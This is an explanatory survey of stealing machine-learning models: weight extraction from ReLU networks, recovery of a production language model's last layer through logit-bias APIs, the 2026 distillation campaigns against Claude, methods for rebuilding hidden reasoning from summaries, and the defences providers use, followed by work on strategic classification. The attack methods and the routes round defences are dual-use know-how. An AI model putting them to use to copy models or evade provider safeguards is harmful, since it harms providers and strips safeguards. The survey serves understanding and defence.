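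Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, estimated that the sorting would take much longer. Based on timings from a small sample, they put the time to sort 100,000 bends for the first layer alone at about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their own method recovered that layer's weights, apart from the signs, in 6.4 hours, although it too used the network's internals to find the bends. Using only labels and about 2 billion queries, they also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image network closer in type to those in practical use.

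### Is the cost really polynomial?

"Polynomial" in these titles means that the number of queries and the computing time grow no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. If they grew exponentially, they would multiply with each added layer or neuron and soon become impractically large.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim for label-only attacks. An outsider can find a neuron's bend only if the neuron switches on or off somewhere within reach, and some neurons almost never do. Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers on two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), and fed them random noise. They compared the neuron that switched least often in each layer and found that it switched more rarely in deeper layers, with a decline that looked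 exponential. The number of bends the attack found for a neuron was roughly proportional to how often that neuron switched.

An attack has to recover the neurons that are always active, because they pass information to every later layer. If it misses one, it gets the next layer wrong, and the error carries forward. It can ignore neurons that are always inactive, since they contribute nothing to the output.

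Carlini and colleagues had acknowledged that their attack would miss any neuron that doesn't help shape the decision boundary, but they didn't expect normal training to produce many such neurons. The two groups disagree about how often these neurons occur in deep networks. Ito and colleagues measured particular networks using one kind of random input, which doesn't prove that every deep network has the problem.

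An outsider can partly recover a neuron that is always active. Such a neuron behaves as if it had no ReLU, so its weights merge with those of the next layer, and the outsider can recover the combination from joins in that layer. The copy may be wrong for an input that does switch the neuron off, but such inputs are extremely rare. This seems good enough for someone who wants a working copy, though it doesn't recover every parameter.

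### The 2026 result on trained networks

In September 2026, the same researchers carried out a complete label-only attack on trained networks (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They copied four networks, two trained on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, each with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. The attack recovered every neuron except those active for at most 1% of random inputs. Shortly before, a group including Carlini had demonstrated a complete attack on an artificial network whose specially constructed weights made the signs much easier to find.

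The new method for finding signs needs no further queries, because the outsider already knows the boundary's direction on both sides of each bend. The target neuron influences that direction only on the side where it is active, so its weights tend to line up more strongly with the boundary there. In a comparison on a wider network, with 50 bends per neuron, this method got 506 of 510 signs right, while the older voting method got 337.

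| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The percentages come from testing the copy on 100,000 random noise inputs from across the input space, not on the kind of image the network was made to recognise.

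The outsider used nearly all the queries to find bends and measure the boundary on either side. Each bend took about 265,000 queries, because the outsider had to measure the boundary's direction very precisely along each of the 784 pixels. The six-layer networks needed 400,000 bends, 20 times as many as the four-layer ones.

These networks are very small. The larger ones have about 14,000 parameters, so the attack used about 7.5 million queries per parameter. Copying a four-layer network would cost about $2.7 million, and a six-layer one about $53 million, at Google's 2016 minimum price of 50 cents per thousand prediction queries. Anyone could train a similar network on the public images for almost nothing.

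The attack also needs conditions that a real service may not provide. The outsider must know the number of layers and neurons and be able to submit any numbers as input. The model must be a fully connected ReLU network that calculates with high precision. A service that accepts ordinary image files allows only 256 levels of brightness per colour, which is far too coarse to measure the angle of a bend.

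An attacker does not always need to know a network's architecture in advance. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, showed how to work it out during the attack when scores are visible. The attacker guesses the number of neurons in a layer and tries to recover the next layer. If the guess is three too high, for example, the recovered weights end in exactly three zeros. Keeping the architecture secret therefore offers little protection to a small ReLU network that returns precise scores.

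Across this line of work, the largest networks are the ones for which researchers used information that an outsider wouldn't have.

| Attack | Answers | Hidden neurons | What the test took from inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 2020 | Scores | 128 in one layer | Nothing |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Scores | 2,048 in eight layers | All weights except their signs |
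| Carlini and colleagues, 2024 | Labels | 832 in four layers | Earlier layers, boundary directions and the sorting of bends |
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Scores | 64 in eight layers | Nothing |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels | 96 in six layers | Nothing |

### The last layer of a language model

None of these methods works on a commercial language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons. The input is text, so an outsider can't change it by a tiny amount. The models are also much larger, return scores with limited precision, and use smooth functions in place of ReLUs, along with components that the attacks can't handle.

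The researchers therefore started with the model's last layer instead. Before a language model chooses its next token (a word or part of a word), it summarises the text so far in a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix **W** to produce a score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden dimension. In the smallest of Meta's original LLaMA models, *l* is 32,000 and *h* is 4,096.

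This makes the scores highly redundant. In a model with five tokens and a hidden dimension of two, each answer contains five scores, but all five are computed from only two numbers. After two answers to different prompts, an outsider can write every later answer as a combination of those two. In general, the number of independent answers, called the rank of the collected scores, equals the hidden dimension, *h*. An outsider can find *h* by collecting slightly more than *h* complete sets of scores and checking when new sets become combinations of earlier ones.

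Rounding errors obscure the number of independent directions, so the researchers look for a sharp drop in how much each further direction contributes. They tested this on six open models, whose true dimensions are public. The estimate was correct to within one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small it was 757 instead of 768, and further investigation showed that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

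The same scores also reveal **W** up to an unknown *h* × *h* matrix that mixes its columns. This ambiguity resembles that of the ReLU neurons, because the rest of the model could undo the mixing without changing any answer.

Commercial services didn't return complete sets of scores. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it let developers make chosen tokens more or less likely. The researchers promoted different tokens in turn, which let them read the whole vocabulary's scores a few at a time. They did this with OpenAI's permission on five of its models, and OpenAI confirmed that every dimension they found was correct.

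| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage, then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they didn't publish the dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models. Finding the dimension took up to 2 million queries for ada and up to 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model.

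After the researchers told OpenAI and Google about the attack, both companies changed their APIs in ways that made it impossible or more expensive. The paper suggests that a provider could stop developers from adjusting token probabilities, let them only ban tokens, or refuse queries that both adjust probabilities and ask to see them. Each option restricts honest developers, who use the adjustments, for example, to keep a model's output within a required format. If a provider hides the probabilities but still allows adjustments, the researchers can reconstruct the scores by watching which token ranks highest, but they need 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25.

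*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) builds on an idea in the original paper's appendix to extract a little more from the same scores. The model rescales its hidden numbers just before the last layer, which forces the scores onto a curved surface called an ellipsoid. Fitting that surface removes about half of the remaining uncertainty about **W**. The 2026 paper also shows that the scores can reveal a bottleneck one layer further down, where the model squeezes its information into fewer numbers than the hidden dimension suggests. An outsider learns something about that layer's shape from this, but not its weights.

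### The distance to frontier models

The last layer is a small part of a language model, and its share shrinks as models grow. It accounts for about 131 million parameters, or 2%, in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 0.4% in the 65-billion version. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to the layers beneath, and wrote that learning the last layer had no immediate practical consequences. The hidden dimension is perhaps more useful to learn, since it hints at a model's total size, which companies often keep secret.

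That secrecy makes it hard to say exactly how far the complete attacks are from working on today's leading models. But even LLaMA's 65-billion-parameter version, released in 2023, has more than 4 million times as many parameters as the largest network that Ito and colleagues copied from labels in 2026. In their experiments, going from four hidden layers to six added only 4% more parameters but required 20 times as many queries. Distillation is a much cheaper way to get a frontier model's abilities, if similar behaviour is good enough.

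## How are language models copied by training on their answers?

In distillation, someone sends questions to a strong model, called the teacher, saves its answers, and trains another model, the student, to answer in the same way. The two models can differ in size and design. Ordinary query access supplies all the text needed, so the distiller can work without the teacher's parameters.

### From saved answers to a trained student

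The first training step is usually supervised fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model on a set of example answers. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, write out what this training tries to minimise. For a question *q* and a teacher's answer made of tokens *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, it is

*L* = −Σₜ ln *P*(*r*ₜ | *q*, *r*₁, …, *r*ₜ₋₁)

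where *P* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, having seen the question and the answer so far. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.1, the token adds 2.3 to the total. At 0.9 it adds only 0.1. Every token is a small lesson, so an answer that shows its working teaches more than a bare result.

Many developers then apply reinforcement learning. The student attempts problems several times each, a computer checks the answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation and reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. In almost every case, reinforcement learning alone worked better than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

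Imitating a teacher first helps reinforcement learning by making the student succeed often enough to learn from its own attempts. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 10,000 attempts. If it makes 64 attempts in training, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%, so there is almost never a success to reinforce. If imitating the teacher raises the success rate to one in 20, the chance becomes 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. There is then usually a success to reinforce, even though the student still fails 19 times out of 20.

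Javaheri and colleagues found that when *k* was large, distillation raised pass@*k*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, more than reinforcement learning did, while reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more. They explain that fine-tuning heavily penalises the student for assigning low probability to anything the teacher wrote, so the student spreads its probability widely and makes more mistakes. Reinforcement learning instead concentrates probability on what already works.

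### What the student acquires

The student learns behaviour and skills in the areas the distiller asked about, but it doesn't get the teacher's weights. A distiller who only wants a useful product doesn't need them.

The student may not acquire the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) warns that models built through unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter and reports no test of a rival's model, but the claim is plausible. Safeguard classifiers are separate models, so a student can't pick them up by imitating answers. The distiller also chooses the questions, and a large collection of coding tasks will contain few refusals to learn from. The student's developer could add its own safeguards, but if it publishes the weights, anyone can try to remove those safeguards. The House Homeland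 Security Committee put the cost of removing them from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

### The campaigns of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | Share of total | What the questions were after |
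|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass censorship |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Use of software tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding by AI agents, and the use and coordination of tools |

DeepSeek used some of its queries to have Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, and Anthropic believes the grades served as rewards for reinforcement learning. Training of this kind isn't distillation in the strict sense, because the student model learns from scores on its own attempts, without copying any text.

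Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies used commercial resellers, which spread traffic over many accounts and mixed it with requests from unrelated customers. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

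The average is about 690 exchanges per account. A later campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba was larger. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, reports 28.8 million exchanges over six weeks through 25,000 accounts. That is about 27 a day for each account, which a keen customer could type by hand. Anthropic says that a single prompt of this kind can look harmless, and that the sign of distillation is the same narrow request arriving tens of thousands of times across coordinated accounts.

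Google and OpenAI also complained in the same month. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google described one campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, and OpenAI sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to copy American models.

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, request data and details of the infrastructure they used. For Moonshot, the request data matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases, other companies in the industry had seen the same activity on their own platforms. Anthropic's account doesn't include the underlying logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

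### How much do the accused companies owe to distillation?

Anthropic wrote that the rapid progress of these companies depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency went further in September, in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, which they concluded from the scale of the campaigns since 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that the advisory named six companies and listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok among the targets.

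The companies have said little in reply. In July Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He didn't explain how the government knew, and Moonshot didn't respond to Johnson's request for comment. DeepSeek faced similar accusations in 2025 over its R1 model, and Javaheri and colleagues note that its researchers rebutted them in *Nature* before the allegations resurfaced. China's government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

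Only the accused companies could measure how much the disputed answers contributed to their models, because it would require training the same model with and without those answers. The number of exchanges is a poor substitute. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were only 1% of the total Anthropic reported, but that is more than the 114,000 examples in OpenThoughts, a popular public dataset for teaching models to reason. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges may represent far fewer complete tasks, because an AI agent can exchange dozens of messages with a model while working on one piece of software.

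Anthropic released Fable in June, and Kratsios made his accusation about Kimi K3 on 22 July, when K3 was already out. If he is right, Fable's answers can have influenced only the last weeks of work on K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Those weeks may have mattered a good deal, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come late in a model's development, but Moonshot would still have had to train the underlying model first.

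Distillation therefore avoids some costs but not others. Anthropic itself argues that extraction on this scale requires advanced chips. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, says that rivals can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10% of the spending, but the article gives no source for the estimate. Qian, an analyst quoted by ASIS International, said that such beliefs shape American policy "whether fully substantiated or not". The public evidence that large campaigns took place seems much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much they contributed.

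### The response in Washington

In an April memo from Kratsios to the heads of federal agencies, the White House accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The White House also promised to share information with AI companies and help them coordinate. Writers at Lawfare doubted that the plan would worry China's laboratories. The State Department later sent a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

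On 20 November two House committees published a report on their seven-month investigation into Chinese models in American products. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) lists unauthorised distillation among its subjects. Its third finding is that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", and that American companies help to supply the training data. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, says the committees drew on hearings, agency advisories and classified briefings. They also examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and the coding company Anysphere use Chinese models.

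Two bills address distillation directly. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, H.R. 8283, would create a public list of distillation attackers and provide a basis for sanctions. It passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee without objection by late July, according to the Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. It had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) was still urging its passage in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The milder AI Cyber Defense Act, which Harrigan and the California Democrat George Whitesides announced in October, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Either bill will lapse if Congress hasn't passed it when the session ends in early January 2027.

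Both bills have to separate theft from a standard research technique. 何 reports that critics of the first bill say it relies too heavily on violations of a provider's terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. The critics would limit the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, require a public summary of the evidence against each company listed, and explicitly protect open-source development and safety research. Without that protection, an outside researcher who broke a company's terms while testing its model might look much like a distiller.

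Johnson notes that the models being copied were themselves built by American AI companies largely from other people's writing and art, and that several lawsuits accuse the companies of doing so without consent or payment.

### Why providers hide the reasoning

A reasoning trace shows users the steps, assumptions and hesitations behind a model's answer. It also helps outside testers tell whether a model can't do a task or is refusing to. But the same text is excellent material for training a copy. Traces from R1, which DeepSeek publishes in full, averaged about 6,100 tokens in one set of 10,000 questions, while the final answer to a mathematics problem may be only a few lines long.

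Leading American providers therefore show summaries of the reasoning. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, found that the summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini had a median length of about 592 tokens and were typically about a quarter as long as the full reasoning. Providers also hide the full text because a trace can contain passwords, private details from a document, or the provider's confidential instructions to the model.

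Distillers evidently want the reasoning that summaries leave out. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to produce step-by-step reasoning in bulk, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Two studies in 2026 tested how much protection a summary of the reasoning gives.

### Rebuilding the reasoning from a summary

Zhang and colleagues published the first in March. They trained a model to write plausible reasoning when given a question, its answer and a short summary. The training examples came from a stand-in, an open model whose traces anyone can read. They then applied the trained model to answers and summaries from GPT-5.4 mini and fine-tuned two students, Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters) and Llama-3.1-8B (8 billion), on the result.

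The table shows the students' accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style math problems, and JEEBench, which also covers physics and chemistry. The weak stand-in had 1.5 billion parameters, and the strong one was the full R1, which is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini.

| What the student trained on | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
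| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Its answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| The weak stand-in's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |
| Reasoning rebuilt with the weak stand-in | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
| Reasoning rebuilt with R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |

Training directly on the answers and summaries seriously harmed the trained model's performance, so summaries stop the most obvious form of copying. Rebuilding the reasoning before training avoided this. In one example that Zhang and colleagues emphasise, Llama scored 52.4% on MATH500 with the rebuilt reasoning, compared with 16.4% when trained directly on the answers and summaries.

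The gains look smaller when compared with a student that had no further training. With the weak stand-in, Qwen gained 2 points on MATH500 and 3.3 on JEEBench, and Llama gained 6.2 and 0.2. The gains with R1 were larger, but training on R1's own traces worked as well or better in three of the four cases, and anyone can get those traces without querying GPT-5.4 mini. Neither student came close to GPT-5.4 mini's own scores of 91.4% on MATH500 and 85.1% on JEEBench. Rebuilt reasoning gave Qwen no improvement and made Llama slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a test of coding, which was the skill MiniMax targeted.

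A second experiment used R1 as the teacher, so the researchers could compare rebuilt reasoning with R1's real traces. Qwen scored 36.3% on JEEBench after training on reasoning rebuilt with the weak stand-in, compared with 43.7% for a student trained on the real traces and 28.3% for one with no further training. The rebuilt reasoning gave about half the improvement that the real traces did. When the researchers rebuilt it from answers alone, without the summaries, Qwen scored only 29.7%, so most of the benefit in this test depended on the summaries.

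The rebuilt traces only partly overlapped with R1's originals. This matters little for distillation, because the traces can be useful for training without being exact copies. When R1 was also the stand-in, training on the rebuilt traces sometimes worked better than training on the originals, probably because the rebuilt ones left out false starts.

The 10,000 queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. At that rate, 16 million exchanges would cost about $280,000, although long coding sessions with a larger model would cost much more. Qwen's score on MATH500 kept rising with more queries, from 67.0% with 5,000 to 80.8% with 15,000.

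### Reinforcement learning closes the gap

In September, Javaheri and colleagues asked what happens when the distiller continues training the student with reinforcement learning. They argue that earlier studies, including Zhang and colleagues', measured the student too early, straight after fine-tuning. A company trying to build the best possible model would have no reason to stop training there.

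The first test used only open models. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Another 3-billion-parameter Llama model, with no special training, expanded summaries of the teacher's reasoning into longer text. Right after fine-tuning, the student trained on these expanded summaries did worse than one trained on the teacher's full reasoning traces. After reinforcement learning, the two scored essentially the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both did clearly better than a student trained without distillation.

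The researchers repeated the test with summaries from three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they could compare the results with training on full traces, and the two student models again performed about equally well. They had no full traces from Gemini, so they relied on analogy with the other two models to interpret its result. All three providers agreed to publication.

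The earlier arithmetic explains the result. A student that learns a crude version of the teacher's reasoning is occasionally right, and reinforcement learning then makes it right regularly. The modest scores in the March study therefore probably understate what a well-equipped company could gain from the same material.

It is less certain whether this holds for frontier models. No student that went through both stages had more than 3 billion parameters, and every test was in mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. Javaheri and colleagues expect the same for coding by AI agents, but they didn't test it. In some runs with the expanded summaries, the student also lost more of its earlier ability to solve easier problems.

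If the result does carry over, summaries aren't worth the loss of transparency. They hide the detail of the reasoning from honest users but barely hinder a distiller who can afford reinforcement learning.

### Altering what the student learns from

A provider could instead alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, shifts the model's choice of words towards ones that make a copy trained on them worse at a chosen task. A stronger shift also makes the original model's answers worse.

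Javaheri and colleagues tested this defence on a small student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at three strengths. These cut the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%, so the mildest would take a teacher from 80% accuracy to 72%. The student was worse after fine-tuning, as intended. But after reinforcement learning, students exposed to the two milder settings almost matched one trained on clean answers and did better than one that had never been distilled. Only the strongest setting did lasting harm to the student, and it also made the teacher useless to customers.

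Ma and colleagues found a way to avoid harming the teacher. In their method, trace rewriting, a second language model rewrites each reasoning trace before the user sees it. It is told to keep the answer correct and the text coherent while making the reasoning less useful for training. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the students had between 1 and 3 billion parameters. Rewriting cut the students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, leaving it below 20% on two mathematics tests. The method worked better on stronger students. When a distiller paraphrased the traces before training, the students' accuracy fell further.

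The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one test and 22% on the other because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. But gpt-oss-120b was about 17 times the size of the teacher, and a company selling its best model has no stronger one to correct its answers.

Ma and colleagues tested the method only against fine-tuning. A student that still gets 15% of problems right would give reinforcement learning plenty of successes to build on, so their result may not last any longer than that of antidistillation sampling. A distiller could also discard the rewritten reasoning and reconstruct the reasoning from the answers, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Honest readers who want an explanation also get a trace that the provider has deliberately made worse to learn from.

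The same technique may be more useful for proving that distillation took place. Ma and colleagues hid a watermark in 10% of the rewritten traces. The watermark is an association that a student model learns and later shows in its answers to certain questions. With 20 test questions, they detected it in at least 99% of trials for each of three students, and wrongly flagged a clean model in at most 2%. Such evidence would help outsiders check accusations of distillation that they currently have to take on trust. It isn't known whether the watermark survives when the distiller rebuilds the reasoning with another model.

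### Locking the hidden reasoning

Anthropic has also restricted what developers can do with reasoning they can't read. Its interface returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted "thinking blocks", which a developer's software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue where it left off. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a rule that the software must send each block back with exactly the instructions, tools and earlier messages that produced it, or the request fails. Anthropic says distillers commonly exploit changes to this context.

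Anthropic phased in the rule during autumn 2026. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since 31 August, because Anthropic sees the most distillation from new accounts. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it covers everyone. On several models, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to that one, can now read it, which makes it harder for banned users to move collected transcripts to a new account. This also protects ordinary customers, because strangers can no longer use the private reasoning in a leaked transcript.

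This creates extra work for legitimate developers. Many shorten long conversations to save money, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through a task, all of which alter the earlier context. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common edits. Developers who can't switch immediately can have the affected blocks removed, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can significantly increase the number of tokens it produces. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

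The rule protects full reasoning traces but doesn't change the summaries. If full traces add as little as Javaheri and colleagues found, a patient distiller can copy the model without them. The rule probably does more to hinder people who want to copy the model's reasoning without paying for reinforcement learning.

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any change to individual answers can stop distillation in general. A mathematician who asks for a complete proof and a company collecting training data want the same text, and leaving out steps spoils it for both. They make an exception for narrow subjects where a provider is willing to turn honest users away. Fable 5 declines many cybersecurity questions, and this reportedly defeated a rival's attempt to distil its skills in that field. Distillers can also buy other people's conversations with a model, which Martindale describes as hard to block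 because the buyer never sends the provider a query.

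## Do people game a decision rule when they can learn it?

A loan applicant needs far less than a working copy of the model to game a lender's rule. Researchers in strategic classification study which rule a decision-maker should choose when it expects gaming, and whether to keep the rule secret.

### The firm, the applicant and the cost of changing

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well the children do at school, so an admissions office might want to count them. But books are cheap, and parents who heard about the rule could buy many that nobody reads.

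The paper models this as a game. The firm publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects each applicant. An applicant with true features *x* can then present different features *y*, at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth +1 to the applicant and rejection −1, so someone who would otherwise be rejected gains 2 by getting in, and changes their features only if the cheapest change that works costs less than 2. The firm wants to accept the applicants whose true features qualify them.

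Since the firm can predict how applicants will respond, it can choose the rule that is most accurate after they have done so. Hardt and colleagues call the accuracy of that rule the strategic maximum:

max over *f* of P[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

where *h*(*x*) is the correct decision and Δ(*x*) is what the applicant presents after seeing the rule.

Many firms, especially in credit scoring, try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret. Hardt and colleagues consider this unreliable because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They hoped that a published rule designed to account for gaming could sometimes work about as well as a secret one.

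### A threshold that allows for gaming

Suppose a firm scores applicants from 0 to 1, with scores spread evenly over that range. Applicants with a true score of 0.6 or above are qualified, but anyone can raise their score by up to 0.2 without becoming better qualified.

If the firm publishes a threshold of 0.6, everyone who starts at 0.4 or above gets in, including the 20% of applicants between 0.4 and 0.6, who aren't qualified. If it publishes a threshold of 0.8, only people who start at 0.6 or above can reach it. The firm then makes no mistakes, but qualified applicants between 0.6 and 0.8 have to inflate their scores to get in.

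Suppose the firm keeps the threshold at 0.8 but hides it, and applicants guess that it is 0.75, perhaps because that was last year's figure. Those between 0.55 and 0.75 raise their scores to 0.75. Those between 0.75 and 0.8 think they have already passed and do nothing. The firm rejects both groups, including every qualified applicant between 0.6 and 0.8. The guessed rule and the real one differ on only 5% of scores, but the firm now makes the wrong decision for 20% of applicants.

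A guess that is too high causes a smaller error. If applicants guess 0.85, those from 0.65 upwards can reach it and get in, and only those between 0.6 and 0.65 give up. The error is 5%, the same as the disagreement. A guess that is even slightly too low produces the full 20% error, because people who inflate their scores stop exactly where they think they will pass.

### The price of opacity

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the firm's error when it hides a rule minus its error when it publishes the same rule. In the example, this is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

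Ghalme and colleagues call the people who get a different decision when the rule is hidden the "enlargement set". In this example, it contains everyone between 0.6 and 0.8. They proved that, in their model, the published rule accepts everyone in this set and the hidden rule rejects them, so secrecy never helps an applicant get in. Secrecy makes the firm less accurate if most of the people it keeps out are qualified, and more accurate if most of them aren't.

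The price can therefore be positive, zero or negative. The table shows what happens in the example when the firm chooses different thresholds and applicants always guess 0.05 too low.

| Real threshold | Guess | Error if published | Error if hidden | Price of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

A firm that sets its threshold at 0.6 without allowing for gaming gains from secrecy when unqualified applicants guess too low and stop just short of the threshold. But if they guess too high, at 0.65, everyone from 0.45 upwards gets in and the error is 0.15, not much better than if the firm had published the rule.

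Ghalme and colleagues also found that the price of opacity is positive whenever the enlargement set is more than twice as large as the published rule's error. The published rule misclassifies every unqualified person in the set, so there can't be more of them than the rule's total error. If the set is more than twice that size, most of the people in it must be qualified.

### A test on loan records

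To estimate how much error hiding a rule might add in practice, Ghalme and colleagues used 20,222 loan records from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They trained a rule with the method of Hardt and colleagues, which is designed for applicants who know the rule and respond to it. They simulated applicants who had to infer the rule from a sample of earlier decisions. The applicants could change six features, including their available credit and the amount they asked to borrow.

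The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. By then most applicants were changing their features in the right direction, but many stopped just short of the boundary, like the people who guessed 0.75.

Secrecy also hurt qualified applicants. When they had few decisions to learn from, about half of them lost loans they would have received under the published rule. Prosper's data also recorded which users knew each other, so the researchers could simulate what particular applicants would learn from their contacts. One applicant would have been approved without changing anything, but nearly all her contacts had been turned down, so she misjudged the rule, changed her features and was rejected. Secrecy therefore favours people who know many other borrowers.

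The experiment based its "correct" decisions on Prosper's own risk scores instead of on who repaid. It also simulated the applicants' responses, so it shows how much a lender could lose if people behave as the theory assumes, but can't show whether they do.

### Rules that change from year to year

Applicants often know the old rules even when the current one is secret. Universities, for example, may publish the cut-off scores from past years. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a firm that keeps revising its rule while applicants respond to a weighted average of the earlier ones. The weights depend on the applicants' memory, described by a number γ between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, they consider only the most recent of those rules, and when it is close to 1, they weight all of them nearly equally.

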